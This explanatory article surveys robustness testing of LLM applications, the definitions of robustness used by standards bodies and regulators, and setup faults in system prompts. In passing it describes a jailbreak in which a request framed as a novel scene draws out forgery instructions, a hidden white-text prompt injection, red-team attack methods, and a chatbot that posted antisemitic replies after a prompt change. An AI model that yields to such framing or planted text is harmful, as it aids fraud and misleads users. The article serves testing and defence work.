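# Robustness Testing of LLM Applications Without Attackers, and Where Adversarial Safety Evaluation Begins

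## What can go wrong with an LLM application when nobody is attacking it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM application is a product built around such a model, such as a customer-service chatbot, a tool that summarises court judgments, or an assistant that searches a company's manuals. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes robustness as "remaining reliable under non-ideal conditions". For LLM applications, the word has come to cover both mistakes that nobody wants and deliberate attempts to make the product misbehave, and testers disagree about whether both belong under the same heading.

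### One question, from keyboard to answer

Suppose a government agency runs a chatbot that answers questions about its grants and subsidies. The agency and its rules are invented, but the chatbot has the parts listed as typical in the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). A resident writes that she started a new job last month and asks whether she can get the childcare subsidy.

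Her message first reaches an input filter, which screens it for abusive or sensitive content. If she had typed her identity number, the filter might remove it. The next step is retrieval. The agency has loaded its policy pages into a knowledge base and cut them into passages, and a search component picks the few that look most relevant to her question. The application then assembles a single text for the model. This text starts with the system prompt, which contains the agency's standing instructions (be concise, rely only on the passages supplied, keep off politics), followed by the retrieved passages and the resident's question. The model writes a reply from that text. An output filter checks the reply for harmful, misleading or private content, and the resident sees whatever gets through.

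The combination of search and a model is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It bases the answer on documents that the agency controls and can update, so the answer depends less on what the model learned in training. The two filters are guardrails, which check inputs or outputs and block those they classify as unsafe.

### Three ways for the chatbot to fail

To save money, someone at the agency cuts the number of passages the search component returns from five to two. The page with the employment condition usually came third. The model now receives two general pages that don't mention employment, and the resident gets a reply with a nonexistent rule that applicants need six months in their current job. Both filters let the sentence through because it contains nothing abusive or private, and she does not apply.

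This is a setup failure, meaning that the cause lies in how the agency built, configured or connected the application. The question was ordinary. IMDA compares RAG to a student in an open-book examination, who can go wrong by missing the right chapter or by finding it and misreading it. Here, the chatbot failed to find the right page. A tester can confirm this by measuring the search component's recall, the share of the passages needed for an answer that it returned. Reading the answers alone may not be enough, because the model might have learned the real employment rule in training and repeat it correctly without the page. The fault would then stay hidden until the agency changed the rule. IMDA recommends testing components even when the output looks satisfactory, for roughly this reason.

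Another resident asks about a grant for electric bicycles. The agency has no such grant, and its documents do not mention one. The search component returns the closest passages it finds, which describe a transport allowance for disabled residents, and the reply gives the amount of that allowance as the amount of the bicycle grant. Every part has run as configured, but the builders had not planned for the question. Testers can call this an unexpected input, meaning one that a user sends in good faith and that the builders did not foresee. Typing errors and odd phrasings also count.

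The application should have abstained on the bicycle question, meaning it should have said that it did not know instead of answering without support. An instruction in the system prompt does not reliably make a model do this. Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) present a testing library developed with GovTech, Singapore's Government Technology Agency, in *Know Or Not*. They note that models keep answering even when told to answer only if certain. They want the model to abstain even when its unsupported answer would have been true, because nobody running the chatbot knows where the model's own memory stops being reliable.

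The last user wants to claim the subsidy with forged payslips. When he asks outright how to make them, the chatbot refuses. He then asks for a scene from a novel in which a retired clerk explains to her nephew, step by step, how she used to forge payslips, and the chatbot writes it with usable instructions.

The chatbot first answered him with a refusal, declining a request it should not fulfil. His second message was a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model fulfil a request it would otherwise refuse. IMDA divides such messages into an attack goal (the forged payslips) and an attack technique (the novel), which lets testers pair one goal with dozens of techniques and see which succeed.

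Prompt injection is a related attack in which someone plants instructions in an application's input or documents to redirect it. An applicant might upload a reference letter with an instruction in white text to describe the applicant as eligible. An official who later asks the chatbot to summarize the letter is an innocent user, even though the chatbot is under attack. Usage of the term varies, and IMDA also counts jailbreaks as prompt injection, calling them the "direct" kind.

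Refusal and abstention can look identical. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is a suitable reply to the forger and a barely acceptable one to the cyclist. A tester who counts such replies without recording why each one was correct cannot later tell refusals from abstentions.

### The scoping proposal

Some testers sort failures like these by whether anybody was trying to cause them. They propose that robustness testing cover non-malicious failures, such as the invented employment rule and the imaginary bicycle grant. The forged payslips would fall under adversarial safety evaluation, which tests whether someone can deliberately make the application produce harmful output or actions. Robustness limited to non-malicious failures is narrow robustness. Broad robustness covers any disturbance, including deliberate attacks. Several published definitions are broad, including IMDA's own, which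 lists adversarial phrasing next to spelling errors.

GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench*, a public scoreboard for language models and guardrails, is probably the closest existing practice to the proposal. Its robustness score measures whether a model abstains when the supplied documents do not contain the answer, and a separate refusal score measures how the model handles harmful prompts. In the August 2026 run, the averages were 58% for robustness and 87% for refusal. GovTech does not cite anyone's intentions as the reason for separating the two scores, so the scoreboard is a precedent for the practice more than for the reasoning behind it.

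Robustness testing and adversarial safety evaluation both rely on perturbations, which are controlled changes to an input or to the setup, made to see whether behaviour changes. Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), who work on business applications at the software company ServiceNow, alter punctuation and white space, switch between data formats such as JSON and YAML, and change the language of the input. None of these edits should affect the answer. The forger's novel is also, in a formal sense, a rewording of the same request, but he chose the wording because he expected it to defeat the refusal.

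### Why the model's own test scores are not enough

An agency has reason to test its application even though developers of language models already test them heavily, partly because the agency has changed what the model receives. In the example, lowering the passage count did not change the model, so testing the model alone could not have revealed the missing page. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides an application into an outer shell of ordinary software, a layer that composes the prompts, and the model at the core. It describes how a formatting error in the shell can produce a faulty prompt, which then produces an abnormal output. Conventional software tests may miss such a fault, and AI evaluations often model the interactions between the layers poorly.

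The added parts can also weaken the model's own protections. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), an account of safety testing at GovTech, cites earlier experiments in which further training on harmless data weakened a model's safety behaviour. In other experiments, adding retrieval or slightly changing the system prompt had a similar effect. Yet the paper notes that most safety benchmarks still test the model without filters, documents or a system prompt.

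What counts as an error also depends on the application. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), contrasts a general model that fabricates a historical fact with a customer-service chatbot that fabricates a refund policy. The same weakness causes different damage, and only someone who knows the real policy can spot the chatbot's error. Whether a reply is acceptable also depends on the operator. Goh and colleagues describe a refund chatbot whose owner, worried about liability, wants it to avoid conversations about self-harm altogether. A standard safety classifier would approve a kind and careful reply on that subject, even though the owner's rules forbid one.

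Model scores still help an agency choose a model, and IMDA suggests using the developer's test results to estimate how likely a given risk is. But they are little help in predicting whether a particular chatbot will quote the childcare rules correctly.

### Who tests, with what, and what a pass is worth

The distinction between the two kinds of failure matters in practice because mostly different people test for them, using different materials. Ma and colleagues describe two research communities that work largely apart. Software engineers want to know whether a system functions as specified, while AI security researchers look for vulnerabilities. The market is similarly divided. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) records that two firms tested the customer chatbot of Singapore's Changi Airport operator in a pilot programme. Guardrails AI ran simulations meant to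 find failure points before customers did, while Prism Eval specialises in adversarial evaluation. According to IMDA, Prism Eval's tool writes an attacking prompt, scores the chatbot's reply and uses the score to refine the next attempt, across six categories of unwanted behaviour such as hate, illegal activities and social engineering.

The two kinds of testing therefore need different skills. For adversarial work, IMDA wants testers who are more technical and know which attack techniques tend to succeed. Finding the childcare chatbot's everyday mistakes takes a benefits officer who knows the actual rule, and such people are scarce. IMDA calls both activities "red teaming", the usual name for probing a system for weaknesses, so a buyer whose contract specifies only red teaming can't tell which one they will get.

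The data differ even more. To catch the invented employment rule, a tester needs the agency's documents, questions like those residents ask, the correct answers, and a log of the passages retrieved each time. Imperfect inputs have to be realistic too. Resaro, a testing firm, used 400 samples to check an assistant that summarises money-laundering alerts, and Resaro had added errors such as missing values and inconsistent figures to 100 of them. Such data seldom exist ready-made, and testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmark datasets for the 17 applications in AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025).

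An adversarial evaluation starts from a list of outcomes the operator wants to prevent and a set of attack techniques. Goh and colleagues wrote 1,600 basic prompts for two public-facing chatbots, then applied attack templates to produce 21 variants of each, adding another 33,600 prompts. Attack templates are far easier to reuse across applications than benefit rules are, although the list of outcomes to prevent still has to fit the operator.

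What an agency can claim from a passing score depends on where the test inputs came from. If the questions in a robustness test resemble those that residents send, a score of 95% correct estimates everyday performance, and the agency can expect about one wrong answer in twenty. A 95% safety score can't be read this way, because attackers don't draw their prompts at random from the tester's list. They keep trying, and they can reuse and share whatever works. Litmus, GovTech's safety-testing service, sets its default threshold at 95% safe responses, so an application tested with 1,600 prompts can pass while giving 80 unsafe replies. IMDA defends the threshold by arguing that most users are benign and that no application can withstand every ingenious attack. It adds that even a single failure on a high-stakes matter calls for investigation, whatever the total score. That seems a sensible policy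 for a government chatbot, but it supports only a modest claim about safety. Goh and colleagues call their exercise "a rough empirical assessment" of susceptibility to simple or common attacks.

Rare faults are hard to rule out, with or without an attacker. IMDA estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts per category of risk. That estimate is too low, because if the prompts are independent, 10,000 of them will reveal at least one such failure only about 63% of the time. Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000. Few agencies will run that many prompts or have anyone to check the answers.

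Passing one kind of test is weak evidence of how an application will do on the other. Goh and colleagues warn that safety scores do not measure usefulness. A chatbot that refused every message would score 100% for safety but never tell anyone about the childcare subsidy. Each result also applies only to the configuration tested. The Changi pilot listed platform upgrades during testing among its difficulties, and in the invented agency, changing one setting made last month's accuracy score obsolete.

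## Which definitions of robustness leave attacks out?

The word "robustness" long predates LLM applications, and many published definitions do not mention attackers. A definition that refers only to unexpected inputs does not settle whether a jailbreak counts as one. Few definitions expressly exclude attacks. The firmest exclusion is in European Union law, which treats accidents as a matter of robustness and attacks as a matter of cybersecurity. People who test LLM applications also use the word inconsistently, and two organisations in Singapore apply it to nearly opposite halves of their work.

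### Older engineering definitions

IEEE 610.12, a glossary of software terms published in 1990 by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), defines robustness as the degree to which a system or component functions correctly in the presence of "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". An invalid input is one that the specification does not allow, such as letters in a date field. Stressful conditions would include far more traffic than a server can handle. The definition does not depend on motive. A tester can feed random characters to a program without knowing whether a careless user or an attacker would type them, since the program should reject them either way.

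The definition is harder to apply to a chatbot, because almost any text is a valid input to a language model. The resident's question about a bicycle grant and the forger's request for a scene from a novel were both ordinary English. Anyone who applies the IEEE wording to an LLM application has to broaden "invalid" to mean something like "unplanned", and whether attacks count depends on how broadly they read it. The glossary doesn't mention attacks, so both sides of the argument can cite it.

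In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Algirdas Avizienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr call the cause of an error a fault and classify faults along eight dimensions. One dimension is motive, meaning whether the person behind the fault had a malicious objective. Others include whether that person acted deliberately and whether the fault originates inside or outside the system.

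Distinguishing malice from deliberateness is useful for the scoping proposal. The official who cut the number of retrieved passages from five to two did so on purpose, to save money, and meant no harm. In the taxonomy, this is a deliberate but non-malicious fault, caused by a bad decision. If the official had typed "2" by accident, the fault would have been non-deliberate, but the effect on the resident would have been the same. "Failures that nobody intends" is therefore a slightly loose description of narrow robustness, because someone may well have intended the change that caused the failure.

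The taxonomy briefly defines robustness as dependability with respect to external faults. This definition is broad because it includes attacks from outside the system. It excludes faults that originate inside the system, such as a programming error in the code that cuts policy pages into passages, which the scoping proposal would count as a setup failure. Narrow robustness relies on the taxonomy's distinction between malicious and non-malicious causes, but the taxonomy's own definition of robustness does not use that distinction.

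Carmakers have drawn a line much closer to the one in the proposal. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard, deals with hazards that arise when a driving function works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, typically when a camera misreads lane markings in low sun. The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who trusts the lane-keeping assistant and stops watching the road. It excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use.

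ISO 21448 sets a scope for safety work rather than defining robustness, but it is a good precedent for leaving attackers out because a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers vehicle cybersecurity. ISO 21448 excludes clear violations of the intended use, which are not always malicious. A bored user who tries to make the childcare chatbot swear has no serious malicious objective, but ISO 21448 would exclude him because he is clearly violating the intended use. A user who pastes in her medical letter and asks for a diagnosis, because the chatbot has been so helpful, would stay within scope.

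### Accidents and attacks in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes different duties on AI systems according to their risk. Its robustness rules apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in education, employment and medical devices. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and covers robustness and cybersecurity in separate paragraphs.

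Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or in its environment, especially those that come from interaction with people or other systems. Of the two paragraphs, it is the one that uses the word "robustness", and it suggests backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve it. Paragraph 5 covers "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". It uses the word "cybersecurity" and lists attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone manipulates the training data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err.

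*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets Article 15 of the Act as requiring both robustness and cybersecurity in order to keep performance consistent, with robustness protecting against unintentional causes and cybersecurity against intentional ones. Under this reading, Article 15 defines robustness narrowly, leaving attacks out, and its definition is probably the most authoritative one available.

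The same paper matches the Act's terms "robustness" and "cybersecurity" to those of machine learning, where researchers use "robustness" for both. Non-adversarial robustness, which corresponds to the Act's robustness, concerns noise and shifts in the data, for example when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine and the images no longer look like those the model learned from. Adversarial robustness, which corresponds to the Act's cybersecurity, concerns inputs that someone has altered to change the output. Nolte and her co-authors offer this mapping only as "an explanatory heuristic".

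Jailbreaks are hard to classify with this heuristic. Nolte and colleagues place them closer to cybersecurity because a jailbreak exploits a weakness to get past safety constraints. But the cybersecurity paragraph covers attempts by unauthorised third parties, and the man with the forged payslips is a member of the public using a public chatbot. It is unclear from the text whether making a prohibited request would make him unauthorised. Prompt injection fits the wording better, because when an official opens a reference letter that contains hidden instructions, the official is the user and the applicant who hid them is a third party.

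Setup failures are easier to classify, because robustness under the Act covers errors "within the system", and the Act regulates whole systems, of which the model is only one component. Nolte and colleagues interpret Article 15 as requiring providers to assess each component and then combine the results. If they are right, a search component that misses the employment rule is a robustness problem under the Act even when the model works correctly.

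The legal division between robustness and cybersecurity is fairly recent. The EU's 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* included resilience to attack in a principle called "technical robustness and safety", and a 2020 Commission white paper still listed it under robustness and accuracy. The Commission moved attacks to cybersecurity in its first draft of the AI Act, in 2021. Recital 27, in the Act's explanatory preamble, still describes technical robustness as including resilience against attempts to alter a system's use. Nolte and colleagues regard this as a remnant of the earlier texts. Recitals are not strictly binding, but the EU's Court of Justice has given them considerable weight, so a lawyer could cite Recital 27 in support of the broader definition.

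The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 causes a further difficulty because it counts unintentional causes of harm as cyberthreats along with intentional ones. Nolte and colleagues object that the AI Act "artificially splits" a concept that the earlier law treated as one. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a provider can use a certificate issued under the Cybersecurity Act to show that it meets the cybersecurity requirement of Article 15. The certificate could then cover some accidental failures that Article 15 treats as robustness problems.

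The label also affects how much a provider has to do. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the robustness duty, which covers errors and faults, is stricter. They suggest this may be because providers can mainly control errors and faults, whereas attackers keep adapting and nobody can anticipate all their methods. If they are right, a provider who can describe a failure as an attack faces a slightly lighter duty, so regulators have a reason to check the description.

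Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, use the word differently when they discuss the same article. In their analysis of misuse, robustness is a system's ability to keep operating as intended when people "deliberately attempt to bypass or subvert its safeguards". This definition covers only attacks because, as they explain in a footnote, the passage deals only with adversarial robustness. They cover the non-adversarial kind earlier in the paper, where they describe robustness as stable behaviour across changing conditions and criticise the Act for reducing it mainly to technical faults, backups and fail-safes.

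Gardhouse and colleagues therefore define robustness broadly but discuss the two halves of the definition in different places. The narrow reading is closer to the statute, which does not use the word "robustness" in its paragraph on attacks. Their usage shows that a reader could easily go wrong by quoting one sentence about robustness from a document that uses the word in two senses.

Article 15 does not yet bind providers of high-risk systems. The obligations for many of them were to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and credit assessment. A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products such as medical devices. If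 the invented agency were in the EU, Article 15 might never apply to a chatbot that only answered questions, but it probably would apply to a version that decided who receives the subsidy.

### Robustness of what, and to what?

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "robustness" without saying of what or to what. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. Anyone who claims it has to specify which aspect of performance should remain stable ("robustness of what") and which disturbances the system should withstand ("robustness to what").

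They arrive at this by trying to repair a simple definition. A model is robust, one might say, when small changes in input cause small changes in output. But this does not specify what counts as small, or which output matters. Their improved version calls a system robust to a certain kind of small perturbation if its performance with the perturbation remains similar to its performance without it. In symbols, let D be a set of ordinary test inputs, T a perturbation that a tester applies to them, and P the score that the tester cares about. The system is robust to T if

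P(D) − P(T(D)) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest drop that the operator will accept. The choice of P settles "of what", and the choice of T settles "to what". Narrow and broad robustness differ only in which perturbations T may include.

Suppose the childcare chatbot answers 90% of ordinary questions correctly, and 86% of the same questions after a tester adds typing errors, a drop of four percentage points. A much worse chatbot might fall from 60% to 59% and look more robust by this measure. Tamponi and colleagues therefore assume that the system already has an established level of performance under standard conditions before robustness testing. They would also set ε lower where the risks are higher, as in clinical decisions.

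The choice of P can also change how robust a system appears. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a filter that selects videos suitable for children with a system that detects shoplifters. For the video filter, including a harmful video is worse than leaving out a harmless one, so the operator should care most about precision, the share of selected videos that are suitable. A shop might accept false alarms if the system catches most thieves, and so care more about recall, the share of thieves detected. A tester who reported the drop in the wrong measure could miss the damage that matters to the operator. Nolte and colleagues warn, in the context of regulation, that a model can appear more robust under some accuracy measures than under others.

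Tamponi and colleagues include an even wider range of perturbations, counting both adversarial attacks and a change in patient population as tests of robustness. They compare two studies of neural networks that classify medical images. In one, researchers trained a network to detect kidney cancer on tissue slides and tested it against six types of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested whether it could still recognise signs of tuberculosis on X-rays from the United States. Both teams measured how well the network distinguished diseased from healthy cases before and after the perturbation.

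Research papers don't agree on a definition either. Tamponi and colleagues found definitions based on tolerance of miscalculated parameters, stable predictions when the input data vary, and handling of unforeseen shifts in real-world data. In computer vision, the word's meanings have ranged from a score on held-out images to resistance to attacks. For text classifiers, one group of researchers defined robustness as the largest set of word substitutions around a given text that leaves the classification unchanged, which they call a maximal safe radius. This last definition depends on whether a harmful substitution exists, regardless of whether a careless writer or an attacker finds it.

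International standards tend to define robustness broadly. According to Tamponi and colleagues, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, on neural networks, describes it as the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances, which no tester could check literally. ISO/IEC 25059, on the quality of AI systems, lists adversarial data as a possible threat alongside unseen, biased and invalid data. A planned third part of the 24029 series should cover both adversarial robustness and shifts in data. European standards bodies have adopted the first part and are preparing the standards that providers will use to show compliance with the AI Act. For a provider in Europe, "robustness" could therefore exclude attacks in the Act but include them in the technical documents that support it.

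The scheme is of limited use for separating accidents from attacks, because T describes a change to the input but not who made it or why. Tamponi and colleagues follow the literature in dividing perturbations into natural ones, which arise spontaneously, and adversarial ones, which somebody constructs to mislead the system. This division usually works for images, because an attacker computes tiny changes to individual pixels that would hardly occur by chance. In text sent to a chatbot, however, a strange spelling can come from a hurried resident or from someone trying to get a banned word past a filter, so the tester has to decide in advance whether to count it as natural or adversarial.

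### How testers of LLM applications use the word

GovTech divides its *Responsible AI Bench* into what it calls "three orthogonal dimensions". The first two are refusal, which is tested with harmful prompts, and robustness, which is tested with unanswerable questions. To test the third, fairness, GovTech has a model write testimonials for students with identical records but names that suggest different genders or ethnicities, then compares the results. An earlier version, the *Responsible AI Benchmark*, listed the refusal tests under "Safety".

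The robustness score is especially narrow because it covers only one kind of unexpected input. A definition of robustness also needs to specify what should stay stable. When GovTech removes the relevant passage, the correct reply changes from an answer to an admission that the model doesn't know. A definition that required stable outputs would count this correct reply as a failure. The definition should instead require the model to stay faithful to the documents it is given.

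Calling the three scores "orthogonal" suggests that they vary independently, which only the results can confirm. The boundary between refusal and robustness loosely follows the user's intention. GovTech separates requests that the model should not fulfil, which test refusal, from questions that it cannot answer, which test robustness. Most attacks therefore fall under refusal, but so do some requests from people who do not know the rules. For example, some of the refusal prompts ask for job advertisements that would breach Singapore's guidelines on fair employment, and a careless employer could request one without intending an attack.

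Among its general principles, GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) defines robustness as "ensuring systems perform reliably and as intended". It treats safety as a separate principle, and security and privacy as another. The security principle is about protecting citizens' data, so harmful text obtained through a jailbreak would more naturally count as a safety failure. GovTech's *Responsible AI Playbook*, a technical guide for government developers, sends readers to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore for guidance on AI security, so, as with cars, a separate document covers at least part of what the narrow definition leaves out.

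Other Singaporean documents define robustness more broadly or less clearly. AI Singapore's *How do I assess model robustness?*, a guide from the national AI programme, follows the country's Model AI Governance Framework in defining robustness as whether a system can function with unexpected inputs. This definition could exclude attacks, but it comes just after the guide cites adversarial examples as the top risk to machine-learning systems, so readers could reasonably think attacks are included. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* explicitly includes them. It expects a robust system to withstand deliberate attacks and manipulation by outsiders as well as unexpected input. It also has a separate entry for security, which covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and data.

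IMDA's definition of robustness includes attacks, but its way of organising tests is narrower. In its Starter Kit, robustness is a goal for every test rather than one of the five risks that an agency should test for. Testers should vary the prompts so that the results reflect real-world use. IMDA pairs robustness with consistency, meaning that repeated runs under similar conditions should give stable results. Vulnerability to adversarial prompts is one of the five risks and has its own tests, while questions outside the application's domain come under hallucination and inaccuracy. An agency that followed the kit would therefore report its jailbreak results separately, much as the scoping proposal recommends.

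AIDX, a Singaporean testing company, offers the sharpest contrast with GovTech. AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025) describes AIDX's test of a health-information chatbot built by Synapxe, the national health technology agency. AIDX tested toxicity and wellbeing, which it groups under safety, with a benchmark of about 500 cases drawn from realistic healthcare situations. It tested robustness through adversarial red teaming, with 14 attack methods. GovTech puts adversarial prompts under refusal and uses robustness for honest questions without an answer, so a buyer could infer almost nothing about one organisation's "robustness score" from the other's.

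AIDX's 14 methods include jailbreaks, goal hijacking and encrypted instructions, as well as misspellings, word swaps and inserted special characters. Under a narrow definition of robustness, a misspelling is one of the most harmless perturbations. AIDX treats it as an attack because it combines misspellings with prompts about dangers such as unsafe self-medication to test the chatbot's guardrails. This classification is reasonable for that purpose, but two testers could apply the same perturbation and classify the results differently.

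Some of the AIDX tests concerned factual reliability. In 12 scenarios about alcohol, an automated agent tried to get the chatbot to give misinformation, using up to five rounds of revised prompts per scenario. A patient might receive the same false statement without trying to elicit it, so a failure would matter under either definition, but it would not show how often ordinary patients are misinformed. One lesson AI Verify Foundation lists from the project is that synthetic adversarial prompts often did not resemble what real users do.

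The case study is also inconsistent, since its opening summary lists the aims of the testing as safety, robustness and compliance, but a later description of the scope replaces "robustness" with "reliability". Operators seem to lean towards the reliability sense. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that companies in its pilot programme saw the highest risk in outputs that were "inaccurate, incomplete or insufficiently robust", and it mentions content safety separately. This is only weak evidence for a narrow definition, because a company can worry about reliability without having decided whether robustness includes resistance to attacks.

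In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST uses an ISO definition of robustness, the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances, and discusses it together with validity and reliability. NIST includes uses that nobody initially anticipated, and says a system in an unexpected setting should minimise potential harm to people. It places concerns such as data poisoning and adversarial examples under a separate characteristic, "secure and resilient". The ISO definition could cover attacks, but the way NIST organises the subject is close to narrow robustness.

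Like IMDA and the AI Act, NIST puts attacks under their own heading. This is more common than defining robustness to exclude them. A tester who wants to report attacks separately from robustness can therefore cite several precedents, but cannot assume that readers will take "robustness" alone to exclude attacks.

| Source | What must stay stable | Which disturbances count | Where attacks go |
|---|---|---|---|
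| IEEE 610.12 (1990) | Correct functioning | Invalid inputs and stressful conditions | Not mentioned |
| Avizienis and co-authors (2004) | Dependable service | All external faults | Inside robustness (broad) |
| ISO 21448 (2022), a scope for safety work | Safety of a driving function | Inadequate design and foreseeable misuse | A separate cybersecurity standard (narrow) |
| AI Act, Article 15, as read by Nolte and colleagues | Consistent performance | Unintentional errors, faults and inconsistencies | Cybersecurity (narrow) |
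| Gardhouse and colleagues | Operation as intended | Changing conditions and attempts to bypass safeguards | Inside robustness (broad) |
| Tamponi and colleagues | The aspect of performance that matters in context | Natural and adversarial perturbations relevant to the use | Inside robustness where relevant (broad) |
| GovTech, *Responsible AI Bench* | Faithfulness to the supplied documents | Questions whose answer is missing | The refusal score (narrow) |
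| Model AI Governance Framework, as cited by AI Singapore | Ability to function | Unexpected inputs | Not mentioned |
| AI Verify Foundation, sample report | Ability to function | Attacks, manipulation and unexpected input | Inside robustness (broad) |
| IMDA | Dependable behaviour | Rewording, spelling errors, off-topic queries and adversarial phrasing | Inside the definition (broad), with a separate risk for testing |
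| AIDX, as described by AI Verify Foundation | Safe responses under attack | 14 attack methods, including misspelling | They make up the robustness test |
| NIST (2023) | Level of performance | Varied circumstances and unanticipated uses | "Secure and resilient" (narrow in practice) |

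## Which failures come from the way an application is set up?

A tester can find setup failures by changing part of the application and asking the same questions again, whereas a test of unexpected inputs changes the questions and keeps the application the same. Researchers have run such experiments on system prompts, retrieval, fine-tuning, guardrails and serving software, and two AI companies have published accounts of setup faults that reached their users. Many of these faults only make answers worse, but several also weaken refusals, sometimes with almost no loss of accuracy, so an accuracy test can miss their effect on safety.

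### Two ways to test a part

Component testing examines the parts inside an application as well as its replies, and IMDA describes two methods. One is to test a part alone. For example, the benefits agency could send its search component a hundred questions from residents and check which policy pages it returns, without running the model. The other, which researchers call an ablation, is to remove or switch off a part and compare the application's replies with and without it.

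An ablation shows whether a part matters to the result. If the childcare chatbot still gives the right employment rule with retrieval switched off, the model learned the rule in training, and a faulty search could go unnoticed because the answers are correct. Operators can't rule this out by instructing the model to use only the documents supplied. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) gave models that instruction and found, in a sample of unsafe answers, that the models frequently added information from their training.

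Ablations can mislead when two parts do the same job. If the input filter and the model would each stop the forger's request, removing the filter changes nothing, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the filter is useless.

### System prompt

The model receives the system prompt with every question, so one badly chosen line can affect every conversation. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to make its programming assistant, Claude Code, less wordy by adding a line to the system prompt that limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating user complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for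 two Claude models, which the earlier, narrower tests had failed to detect. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after releasing it.

A system prompt can also change without anyone meaning to edit it. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation, which blames a code update that unexpectedly added outdated instructions that stayed live for 16 hours. xAI used ablations to find the lines responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. Grok then echoed extremist posts in a thread when it should have declined to join in. An instruction to match a customer's tone would be ordinary for a helpdesk chatbot,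 but Grok was replying to anyone on X.

Grok's case is only partly a setup failure, because some users were provoking it. Engadget reports, though, that some of the offensive replies came unprompted. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a separate, deliberate edit a few days earlier, in which xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Outsiders can't tell how much that edit contributed.

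Old instructions are a general maintenance problem. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) studies 407 leaked or reconstructed system prompts from 62 vendors. It treats prompt maintenance as software engineering and tracks how prompts grow and how often vendors revise them.

Controlled experiments show more clearly what wording can achieve. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tests whether a system prompt makes a model better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or only more likely to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same user requests under system prompts with eight different priorities, such as refusing unsafe requests, answering directly or asking for clarification. They wrote each priority at three levels of precision, with three variants per level.

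To separate the two effects, they used a pair of measures from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, F the share of safe requests that it wrongly refuses, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the model distinguishes better between safe and unsafe requests, and a lower c means it refuses more readily, whatever the request.

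Prompt wording mostly changed c, which averaged 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusal and 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering. The difference went in the same direction in all 13 models. Effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. At these values of c, a model with a d′ of 2.4 would refuse 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones under the refusal prompt, compared with 74% and 4% under the answering prompt. An agency that adds a stern sentence to its system prompt should therefore expect the model to refuse more forgers but also more parents. More precise instructions also made models more willing to refuse, but didn't reliably make them better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. This evidence comes mainly from ten open-weight models, which received 850 requests each. The three frontier models received only 28 to 30 each.

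A prompt's length may affect task performance less than its content does. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports a test in which researchers roughly doubled the length of a small model's system prompt by repeating it. The model's score for using software tools went from 22.9 to 23.6, well within the normal variation between runs. With a prompt of about the same length that contained useful extra instructions, the model scored 37.5. Safety may be more sensitive to length, since Goh and colleagues cite work in which changing a prompt's length compromised safety.

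### Retrieval

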